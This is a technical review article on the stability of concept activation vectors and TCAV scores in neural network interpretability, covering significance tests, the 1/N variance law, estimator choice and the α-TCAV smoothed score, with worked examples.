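# The stability of concept activation vectors across layers, training seeds and datasets

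## What is a concept activation vector, and what would make it stable?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that researchers use to represent a concept people have a word for, such as "striped" or "red". CAVs are used in interpretability research, which tries to explain why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced them along with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV uses the direction to compute a score between 0 and 1 that roughly measures, for example, how consistently "striped" pushes an image classifier towards the answer "zebra". The concept need not be one of the labels in the network's training data. Anyone with a few dozen pictures of striped things can run this test on a trained network without retraining it, and researchers have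 since done so with classifiers for skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides.

The direction depends on which pictures are used to compute it, though. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes a practitioner who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, with the same network and concept. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept matters to the class, while 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect. How reliable such a score is depends on how much the direction moves when the pictures, the layer or the network itself changes.

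### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network for images is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes a picture as a list of pixel values, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The list that a layer produces for a picture is the picture's activation at that layer. If the layer produces 512 numbers, the activation can be treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Many image layers arrange their numbers in a grid of width *w* and height *h* with *c* values at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list of *w* × *h* × *c* numbers.

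The network's final layer produces one number for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". This number, called the logit, is the network's raw score for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

Cutting the network at some layer *l* gives two parts. The lower part, $f_l$, maps a picture to its activation, and the upper part, $h_{l,k}$, maps an activation to the logit of class *k*. The gradient of $h_{l,k}$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would rise if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The slope in any other direction is the dot product of the gradient and that direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Where the upper part of the network is nonlinear, these slopes differ from picture to picture.

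### From striped pictures to a TCAV score

The procedure starts with two sets of pictures, which together make up the probe dataset. One set contains concept examples, here photographs of striped things, and the other contains reference examples, usually random photographs. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the widely used software library Captum, uses 120 striped textures and 120 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Smaller sets can work. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, found with a search engine, to show that "arms" mattered to a network's classification of dumbbells.

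The analyst runs both sets of examples through the network up to layer *l*, without changing its weights, to get two clouds of points. A linear classifier, a simple model that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then learns to tell the striped cloud from the random one. It seldom does so perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy at 80–95%. The CAV, written $v_C^l$ for concept *C*, is the vector at right angles to that boundary (its normal), pointing to the striped side.

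For each picture *x* of a zebra, the analyst now computes the slope of the zebra logit along the CAV. This is the sensitivity score:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

A positive value means that a small push of the activation towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which that happens, where $X_k$ is the set of all pictures of class *k*:

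$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of pictures } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of all pictures in } X_k}$$

A score near 1 means that the concept mostly favours the class, a score near 0 means that it mostly counts against the class, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1,000. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a class whose sensitivities are all zero gets a score of 0, the same as a class whose sensitivities are all negative.

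### A case small enough to do by hand

In a layer with only two neurons, activations are points $(a_1, a_2)$ in a plane. If one striped picture is at (5, 4) and one reference picture is at (1, 1), the boundary that separates them with the widest margin runs halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. Its normal is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), which we scale to length 1 to get the CAV $v$ = (0.8, 0.6).

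Let the upper part of the network compute the zebra logit as $3a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$, so that the first neuron always helps and the second hurts more the larger it gets. The gradient is then $(3, -a_2)$. Three zebra pictures have activations (6, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5). Their sensitivity scores are

- 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8
- 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.6
- 3 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = −0.6

Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. If we swap the reference picture for another at (2, 0), the normal becomes (3, 4) and the CAV becomes $v'$ = (0.6, 0.8). The same three zebras now score 1.0, −0.6 and −2.2, so the TCAV score drops to 0.33. The conclusion changes from "stripes favour zebra" to "stripes count against it", even though the network and the striped picture are the same.

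The logit includes a squared term because a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 if everything above the chosen layer is linear, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV*. If the logit is $w \cdot a + b$, its gradient is $w$ for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity $w \cdot v$ and all fall on the same side of zero. Many standard image networks are linear after their last pooling step, and Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their tests.

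### The significance test

Any two sets of images yield a CAV. Even if both sets are random photographs and one is labelled the concept, the classifier will still find a boundary with a normal. To guard against such meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples, draw a new reference set, refit the classifier and recompute the TCAV score, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score is further from 0.5 than the scatter in the scores would explain, and halve the permitted error rate because they test two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). In the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test filtered out the concept "dotted" at one of the middle layers, although it had a high score for zebra there.

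Later users run fewer repetitions and often choose another baseline. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained to separate two sets of random pictures. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to differ in spread, and require a p-value below 0.01. Aslam and colleagues also use 30 CAVs, with a threshold of 0.05. The average score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5 but can differ from it.

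A weakness of the test is that unreliable scores can pass if the run is repeated often enough, because the test concerns their average, which becomes more precise with more runs. Scores that average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 fail with 30 runs (t ≈ 0.8) and pass easily with 500 (t ≈ 3.4), though a single run is equally unreliable in both cases.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied the t-test to GoogLeNet's scores for two pairs of concept and class that look unrelated, colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark". The effect was significant at every layer they tried. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the pictures, refits the vector, and counts how often a vector from shuffled labels gives a score at least as far from neutral as the real one. Combined with their own sensitivity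 measure, RCAV, the permutation test cut the rate of positive findings to 5% for the apron and 13% for the shark, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. Changing the test was not enough by itself, because TCAV's own score for the shark pair was still significant 60% of the time under the permutation test.

Nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet doesn't use colour to label aprons, so "false positive" is a presumption here. But the t-test also passed every result when Pfau and colleagues reran two of the original TCAV experiments, and a test that passes everything gives no information. Passing the standard test is therefore only weak evidence that a CAV is meaningful.

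### What can change, and what "seed" means

The test varies the reference examples and nothing else. A concept direction depends on at least five other choices:

| What changes | What stays the same | Do the old and new vectors share a space? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference examples | Network, layer, concept examples, estimator | Yes |
| Concept examples | Network, layer, reference examples, estimator | Yes |
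| Estimator (support vector machine, logistic regression, difference of means) | Network, layer, all examples | Yes, once scaled to equal length |
| Layer | Network, all examples, estimator | No: other neurons, often a different number of them |
| Training seed | Architecture, training data, all examples | No: equal in size, but neuron 7 in one network has no tie to neuron 7 in the other |
| Architecture | All examples | No |

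In the first three rows, the analyst can measure the angle between the two vectors directly. In the last three, the vectors lie in different spaces, so the analyst needs a mapping from one space to the other, and has to define what "the same direction" means before testing for it.

Researchers have analysed the effect of the reference examples most precisely, probably because these are the easiest to vary. Wenkmann and Garreau note that labelled concept pictures are scarce (a typical concept in Broden, a standard collection, has about 50), while random pictures are very easy to get.

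The word "seed" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to two different sources of randomness. A seed is the number from which a program starts its random draws. One seed determines which example pictures are used to compute the CAV. A redraw computes the CAV again on the same trained network with newly sampled examples, which takes little time. The other seed, the training seed, determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so changing it means training a new network.

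Researchers use "seed" both for the random choice of examples and for the starting weights of the network. When Nicolson and colleagues report "30 different random seeds" in their skin-lesion experiment, they mean 30 reference sets for one network. An appendix to *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, reports average cosine similarities "across seeds" of 0.90 and 0.97 on its two tasks. Those figures compare vectors from two resamples of the example texts on a single copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, so they don't measure stability across models trained from different starting weights. The "multiple training runs" of Kim and colleagues are runs of the linear classifier, not the network. Schnoor and colleagues report the two kinds of seed separately, with three network seeds and 250 redraws for every setting.

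### How to measure stability

The commonest yardstick is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two CAVs in the worked case have a cosine of 0.96, which is an angle of 16 degrees. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two CAVs is far above chance, even though the vectors are more than 70 degrees apart.

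A high cosine can also reflect a shared average activation or reused examples rather than a stable direction. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) raises the first problem for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Unless the average activation is subtracted first, directions learned in separate runs can look alike because they all lie close to it. A CAV contrasts two sets of examples, which removes most of the shared average. But the standard procedure reuses the same concept examples in every redraw, so half of the data behind any two vectors is identical, and their cosine will tend to be higher than if both sets were new.

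Wenkmann and Garreau use the summed variance of the vector's entries. Compute the CAV many times, take the variance of each entry over the redraws, and add these up:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \sum_j \text{Var}(v_j) = \text{Tr}(\text{Cov}(v))$$

The summed variance is zero only if the vector never changes, and Wenkmann and Garreau prove that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* as the number *N* of reference examples grows. Doubling every entry of the vector quadruples the variance, so raw figures from different layers or estimators are hard to compare. For CAVs scaled to length 1, the summed variance equals one minus the average cosine similarity between independent redraws, so the two measures carry the same information. In the worked case, the variance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

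Both of these describe the vector, but users of TCAV mostly care about the score. The natural measures for the score are its spread over redraws and which side of 0.5 (or of the random baseline) it falls on. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half of the redraws score 0 and the other half score 1.

The score can be unstable even when the vector is stable. In the worked case, the score fell on the wrong side of 0.5 despite a cosine of 0.96, because a small rotation of the vector changed the sign of one zebra's near-zero sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau observed the same on real networks, where the spread of the score often stops shrinking while the vector continues to stabilize.

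### Repeatable, accurate, rightly named

If 500 redraws of the reference pictures give nearly the same direction and score, the choice of reference pictures had little influence on the result. The direction could still be wrong, because all 500 fits used the same striped pictures. If most of those are close-ups of fabric, every fit picks up "close-up of fabric" along with the stripes. Redrawing the reference pictures measures variance but cannot average out this bias, however many are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau state that their results concern stability and do not settle which method works best in use.

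An accurate CAV would point in the direction the activation moves when someone adds the concept to a picture and changes nothing else. Checking this requires pairs of pictures with and without the concept, which rarely exist unless an experimenter makes them. Pfau and colleagues made them from slides of lymph node tissue. They trained a tumour classifier on slides in which the cancerous tissue had extra contrast, then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much the output moved. At an early layer, TCAV's sensitivity scores ranked the images no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.09 with the true effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. RCAV reached 0.85. It takes a step of fixed size along the CAV and runs the rest of the network from there, whereas TCAV uses the slope at the starting point. At three later layers, TCAV put 68–70% of image pairs in the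 right order, compared with 83–91% for RCAV. Both measures start from a CAV, so TCAV's poorer results probably come from using the slope rather than from an inaccurate CAV.

Kim and colleagues got a more favourable result from their own controlled test. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed that measure in the two classes they report. The experiment is small and its ground truth is approximate, but it shows that TCAV scores can correctly reflect what a network uses.

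Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept for a prediction. The linear classifier's accuracy measures encoding, while the sensitivity scores are meant to measure use. A classifier that separates striped from random pictures 96% of the time shows only that the information is present at that layer.

A CAV is labelled according to the pictures used to build it. Nicolson and colleagues observe that this assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. That assumption may be false, since a CAV found for one concept can also respond to another, which they call entanglement. Kim and colleagues found a mild case when they used a CAV built from photographs of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they connected with the suits and ties that executives wear.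 Such a vector could come out the same on every redraw and separate executives from random photographs very well, but an analyst who used its score to measure the influence of "CEO" on some class would still be measuring, in part, the influence of suits.

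## How much do the vector and its score change when the random examples are redrawn?

Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under certain assumptions, that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/*N* as the number *N* of reference examples grows. They also observed that the TCAV score often stops getting steadier as *N* grows, and they recommend averaging the score over several runs. Schnoor and colleagues propose a different score, α-TCAV, and advise against splitting the examples into several runs.

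### Why the vector settles

The 1/*N* law is easiest to see for the difference-of-means CAV, which is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the reference examples. With the concept examples held fixed, only the average of the references moves between redraws. An average of *N* independent draws has 1/*N* of the variance of a single draw. If $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations, the summed variance of the vector is therefore

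$$\text{Tr}(\text{Cov}(v_N)) = \frac{1}{N}\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma_z)$$

This is exact for every *N*. The typical distance between the vector and its long-run average shrinks more slowly, by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in *N*.

A classifier CAV has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau concentrate on logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation *a* belongs to the concept set as $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta \cdot a)})$. The fit chooses the intercept $\alpha$ and the coefficients $\beta$, with a penalty on long $\beta$, and $\beta$ is the CAV. They keep *n* concept examples fixed and let the number of references grow without limit. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

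- The references surround the average concept activation. In whichever direction one looks from that average, a non-negligible share of the references lies there.
- The intercept falls at the right speed. As references come to outnumber concept examples, the classifier has to treat any given example as less likely to show the concept, and $N e^{\alpha}$ must approach a fixed number.
- The fitted vector $\beta_N$ approaches some fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
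- Extreme reference activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite. Any layer whose activations are bounded satisfies this.

Under these assumptions the error of the vector, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \rightarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

Under one further technical condition, the variance of the vector falls as 1/*N*. The variance of any single input's sensitivity score falls at the same rate, because the score is the dot product of the vector with that input's gradient.

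The theorem relies heavily on the third assumption. It assumes that the vector converges and gives the rate of convergence. Wenkmann and Garreau support the assumptions with empirical checks.

The equations in their proof also reveal where the vector settles. Give each reference activation *z* the weight $e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}$, so that references resembling the concept count for more. The limiting vector is the one for which the weighted average of the references lands on $\bar{x}$, the average of the concept examples, apart from a correction for the penalty $\lambda$:

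$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\, e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}]} = \bar{x} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\beta_\infty$$

So in the limit, the CAV depends on the concept examples only through their average activation and their number. Two sets of 50 striped pictures with the same average activation would give the same CAV, however different the individual pictures are. Changing the pool of references would also change the vector.

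The original TCAV software uses another loss by default, the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem for this loss is less useful because it averages the loss over all examples, and the concept examples make up a vanishing share of that average as *N* grows. They drop out of the limiting problem, so the vector converges to one that does not depend on the concept. With this loss and a very large reference set, the two sets should have equal total weight, as they do in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem for concept activation regions, a non-linear relative of CAVs.

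### From 10 to 300 references

To test the 1/*N* law, Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each from a fresh sample of references, and measured the variance among them. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They drew the references from pools that ranged in size from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts.

They used four types of data. For images, they used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and several other classifiers. For tables, they trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, and in SmolLM2, a small chat model. For images combined with text, they used the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

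The variance fell with *N* everywhere, and they describe the decline as roughly 1/*N*. They also fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the measurements, where *b* is a floor that more references can't remove. A pure 1/*N* law has no floor, and the variance would fall 30-fold between *N* = 10 and *N* = 300. The fitted curves imply the following:

| Estimator | ResNet-50, layer 2 | Fall from *N* = 10 to 300 | BERT, encoder layer 2 | Fall from *N* = 10 to 300 |
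|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 21-fold | 2.42/*N* + 0.000 | 30-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 6.9-fold | 4.02/*N* + 0.121 | 3.9-fold |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 1.6-fold | 2.69/*N* + 0.215 | 2.2-fold |

The law fits difference of means well, logistic regression only in part, and hinge loss hardly at all. Hinge loss is the default, so an analyst who keeps it and raises *N* from 10 to 300 may remove only a third to a half of the variance.

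Wenkmann and Garreau don't explain the floor. One possible cause is the classifier's training, which processes the examples in random order and may stop before it reaches the best solution. But they found that the classifier's random starting values made almost no difference for logistic regression on the tabular data. They did not check this for hinge loss.

Other settings changed the size of the variance but not its general downward trend. For example, stronger regularization (a heavier penalty on long vectors) lowered the variance. Some of that reduction may be an artefact, because the penalty shortens the vector, and a shorter vector has a smaller summed variance even if its direction is no more stable.

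### The concept examples are a sample too

All of these figures hold the concept examples fixed. But another analyst would have collected different striped pictures, and that is a source of variance as well. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the covariance of the difference-of-means CAV when both sets are random. With $n_1$ references and $n_2$ concept examples it is

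$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{1}{n_1}\Sigma_1 + \frac{1}{n_2}\Sigma_2$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the reference and concept activations. More references shrink the first term and leave the second alone.

Suppose both groups are equally spread out and there are 50 concept examples. Going from 50 to 500 references cuts the variance from redrawing the references by 90%. The full variance falls by only 45%, from 2/50 to 1/50 + 1/500, and even an unlimited supply of references would only halve it. Once there are many references, adding a few concept examples reduces the full variance more than adding thousands of references.

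Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the general point in an appendix, where they varied the number of concept examples instead. The vector became more stable as that number increased in all four types of data. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

Redrawing examples from one pool also doesn't measure the effect of choosing a different pool. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues illustrate the danger with an attack on a small image classifier, in which they manipulate the CAV so that the sensitivities of chosen classes shift to one side of zero. The attack works on the activations directly, so it is a worst case and not an estimate of the effect of an ordinary change of pool.

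### Why the score can keep changing

Let μ be the true sensitivity of one zebra picture, the value it would have if the CAV were trained on unlimited examples. The computed sensitivity varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√*N*, where σ depends on the picture and the layer. If μ is positive, the computed sensitivity has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*.

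For μ = 0.1σ, that probability is 16% with 100 references, 2% with 400, and less than 0.1% with 1,000. For μ = 0.01σ, it is still 43% with 300 references and 16% with 10,000. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative for any *N*. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points.

More zebra pictures don't solve the problem, because all the pictures in a run share the same CAV. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 zebras are borderline. If their signs flipped independently, the flips would mostly cancel out and the score's standard deviation would be only 0.005. But pictures with similar gradients flip together. If all 100 do, the score jumps by 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.05.

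The measured scores behave roughly like this. At layer 2 of ResNet-50, with logistic regression, the fitted curve for the score gives a standard deviation of 0.073 at *N* = 10 and 0.038 at *N* = 300. At the fourth encoder layer of BERT, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.15 over the same range. If the variance fell as 1/*N*, these standard deviations would have shrunk by a factor of 5.5.

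Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau largely to borderline points, though they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Their curves suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When difference of means replaces logistic regression at the same BERT layer, with the same texts, the score follows the 1/*N* law almost exactly, and its standard deviation falls from 0.21 to 0.04. Some of the plateau under logistic regression therefore probably comes from the vector, whose own variance also levels off above zero.

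Aslam and colleagues also found that the score depends strongly on the estimator. They tested the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond" in an Inception-v3 network trained on photographs of faces. At the last block, 30 support vector machine CAVs gave scores with a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which match 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0. Everything above that block is linear, so the directional derivative has the same sign for every image in the class, and each CAV scores either 0 or 1. CAVs computed by difference of means scored 1 in every run.

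Aslam and colleagues found that difference of means gave scores with a lower average standard deviation in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. On skin lesions, though, its scores still had an average standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.23, depending on the network. A steadier score also isn't necessarily more accurate, since the vectors from difference of means and from a classifier can point in different directions.

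### Averaging over several runs

Kim and colleagues already recommended repeating the procedure and averaging the scores. Suppose an analyst has *R* reference examples in total. They split these into *s* separate sets of *R*/*s* examples, compute a CAV and a TCAV score $T_j$ from each, and report

$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j$$

The random sets don't overlap, so for a fixed concept set the scores are independent, and the variance of the average of *s* scores is the variance of one score divided by *s*. Averaging also helps with borderline inputs, whose effect on any one score remains as random as a coin toss even with a better vector.

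Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, dividing 2,000 references into varying numbers of sets. The variance of the average score fell as the number of sets rose, even though each set became smaller. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score, although computing time rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling of the number of runs in their experiments. For a stable vector, to be used for steering a model or removing a bias, they recommend difference of means with as many references per run as is feasible.

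Schnoor and colleagues point out another drawback of splitting the budget. Each CAV comes from fewer examples and is noisier, so more of the clear-cut inputs also get the wrong sign. This pulls the expected score towards 0.5. Two analysts studying the same network and concept, one with 50 references per run and the other with 500, should expect different average scores, however many runs they do.

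### α-TCAV: replacing the sign with a smooth curve

In the original TCAV, each input casts a vote of 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues noted that one could also use a score that takes the size of the sensitivity into account. α-TCAV does this by replacing the vote with

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

where *S* is the sensitivity and α > 0 controls how steep the curve is. A large positive sensitivity still gives a vote near 1 and a large negative one a vote near 0, but a sensitivity near zero gives a vote near 0.5. The class score is the average vote. As α grows, the curve approaches the hard step of ordinary TCAV, and as α approaches zero, every vote becomes 0.5.

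Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α using the Gaussian model from above, in which the sensitivity of a given input is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*. In their notation, *N* is the whole sampling budget, including concept examples.

The calibrated choice is $\alpha^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$. If the analyst has no prior opinion about μ (a flat prior), then after observing *S* their belief about μ is a normal distribution centred on *S* with standard deviation σ/√*N*. The probability that μ is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}S/\sigma)$, which is the calibrated vote and also equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test of whether μ is positive. The vote measures confidence in the sign of μ, not the strength of the effect, so with enough examples a picture that stripes help only very slightly will get a vote near 1.

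The mean-matching choice is $\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{N/(s-1)}$. It gives the same expected vote as splitting the budget into *s* runs and averaging, but needs only one CAV. With *s* = 10, its curve is a third as steep as the calibrated one.

### A neutral input and a weakly positive one

For a neutral input, with μ = 0, the variances of the four votes are easy to work out. Let *s* = 10.

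- The ordinary TCAV vote is a fair coin toss, with variance ½ × ½ = 0.25.
- The average of ten such votes has variance 0.25/10 = 0.025.
- In the calibrated vote, $\sqrt{N}S/\sigma$ follows a standard normal distribution. Applying Φ to it gives a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the variance of such a number is 1/12 ≈ 0.083.
- The mean-matching vote has variance $\arcsin(1/s)/2\pi$, which is about 0.016 for *s* = 10. That is 36% less than averaging ten runs.

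For a neutral input, none of these variances depends on *N*, so the two recommended versions of α-TCAV reduce how much the vote varies but don't make it settle as *N* grows. A vote with a fixed α would settle, because α would not grow with *N*, but it would have neither of the two interpretations above.

Inputs that aren't neutral behave differently from neutral ones. The table applies Schnoor and colleagues' formulas to an input with a weak positive effect, μ = 0.1σ, again with *s* = 10. Each cell gives the expected vote, followed by its variance.

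| Vote | Neutral, any *N* | Weakly positive, *N* = 100 | Weakly positive, *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one run | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.84; 0.13 | 0.999; 0.0008 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.50; 0.025 | 0.62; 0.023 | 0.84; 0.013 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 0.50; 0.083 | 0.76; 0.056 | 0.99; 0.0016 |
| α-TCAV, mean-matching | 0.50; 0.016 | 0.62; 0.014 | 0.84; 0.006 |

All four votes converge to 1 as *N* grows, but the ordinary vote does so much faster than the average of ten runs. Splitting 1,000 examples across ten runs makes this input's vote less accurate and more variable. Averaging helps with neutral inputs but makes the vote worse for clear ones like this.

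Low variance alone also doesn't make a score good, since a score that was always 0.5 would have zero variance. We can also compare the scores by their mean squared error from the right answer, which is 1 for this input. With 100 examples, the calibrated vote has the lowest error, at 0.11, compared with about 0.16 for the other three. With 1,000 examples, the ordinary vote has the lowest error, at 0.0008, followed by the calibrated vote at 0.0018. The two scores that lean towards 0.5 have much larger errors, at 0.03 to 0.04.

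### A separate scale for each input

The noise level σ differs between inputs, because each has its own gradient. Schnoor and colleagues warn against estimating it from the spread of sensitivities across a class, since that spread mixes real differences between pictures with errors in the CAV. Instead, they estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the CAV once and project it onto the gradient $z_i$ of each input:

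$$\tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma z_i, \qquad t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad \text{class score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(\kappa t_i)$$

Here *m* is the number of inputs in the class, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of input *i*'s sensitivity over redraws of the CAV. Setting κ = 1 gives the calibrated score, and κ = 1/√(*s* − 1) gives the mean-matching one. Doubling the length of the CAV doubles both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$, so the score doesn't change. An input whose gradient is zero gets a vote of 0.5, so a class with no sensitivity no longer scores 0.

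We can try this on the two-neuron example of the previous section, where swapping one reference picture changed the CAV from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) and lowered the TCAV score from 0.67 to 0.33. If each entry of the CAV varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the three zebras, whose gradients are (3, −1), (3, −3) and (3, −5), have τ values of 0.63, 0.85 and 1.17. With the original CAV, their sensitivities are 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6, which gives calibrated votes of 0.998, 0.76 and 0.30 and a class score of 0.69. With the new CAV, the class score is 0.40. The mean-matching score for *s* = 10 moves from 0.62 to 0.46. Smoothing therefore reduces the change in score from 0.33 to 0.28 with calibrated votes and to 0.16 with mean matching, but both scores still cross 0.5.

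For whole classes, Schnoor and colleagues prove that the mean-matching score has the same expected value as the average of *s* runs and never has a larger variance. This is because the score equals the expected result of the *s* runs given their pooled CAV, so it excludes the noise from how the examples happened to fall into sets. The proof assumes normally distributed CAVs and a known Σ, so the guarantee may not hold exactly when Σ is estimated.

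### The test on bird images

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labeled by species and visible attributes. They froze the pretrained layers of the image network ResNet-18 and trained a new non-linear classifier on top three times, with different seeds. The frozen layers are identical in all three networks, so this experiment doesn't test whether a concept direction persists after full retraining. For ten attributes and ten species, they computed 250 difference-of-means CAVs at each of three example counts (40, 160 and 400), and used *s* = 5 for the averaged score.

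The variance of the CAV fell approximately as 1/*N*, and the variance of the class scores fell more slowly. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. Mean-matching α-TCAV varied the least, and its error was close to that of the five-run average. The choice of score hardly affected which concepts ranked highest. The mean-matching score ranked them almost exactly as the five-run average did, and the calibrated score ranked them almost exactly as ordinary TCAV did. Smoothing therefore helps little when an analyst only wants to know which of several well-separated concepts matters most.

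Accuracy was measured against two reference directions. The pooled direction is the difference between all reference examples with the attribute and all those without it. It partly captures species, because some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others. The species-balanced direction compares birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averages over species. The calibrated score agreed best with the pooled direction, while the mean-matching score was generally the more robust choice when measured against the species-balanced direction. The error of some smoothed scores relative to the species-balanced direction rose slightly with more examples, because the CAV was settling on a somewhat different direction.

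Schnoor and colleagues tested individual votes only on inputs whose correct sign was clear, meaning that the reference sensitivity was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero. This is sensible, since a neutral input has no correct sign to compare with. But it excludes the borderline inputs they designed the method for, so the case for smoothing those votes still rests mainly on the Gaussian model.

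### Several runs or one?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs for a stable score, and Schnoor and colleagues recommend one CAV from the whole budget. These recommendations concern different scores, so they conflict less than they appear to. Wenkmann and Garreau looked only at the variance of ordinary TCAV, and found that the score varies less with several runs than with one. Schnoor and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that splitting the budget pulls the score towards 0.5, and that a smooth score from a single vector can have the same mean with less variance.

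With the ordinary sign-based score, whether to split the budget into several runs and average the results depends on the inputs. Averaging is clearly better if a large part of the class is borderline. If most inputs have a definite sign and the budget is large, borderline inputs contribute little variance and splitting mainly adds bias. An analyst can check this by computing the score with two run sizes. If the score is further from 0.5 with the larger runs, the smaller runs were too noisy.

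If the analyst is willing to change the score, α-TCAV makes better use of the examples, at least for difference-of-means CAVs. Their covariance can be computed directly from the activations already collected, and $\tau_i^2$ requires only the variance of each group's activations along the input's gradient. The covariance of a classifier CAV is harder to obtain, because the analyst would have to use a large-sample formula like Wenkmann and Garreau's or refit the classifier many times, which loses much of the saving.

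Repeated runs also show how much the class score varies, which the standard significance test needs and a single CAV can't show. The values of $\tau_i$ give the uncertainty of each vote but not of their average, because all the votes depend on the same vector and their errors don't cancel. A cautious analyst could compute the reported score from the whole budget and also redraw both the concept and the reference examples a few dozen times to put an error bar on it.

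## Which way of computing the vector gives the most faithful direction?

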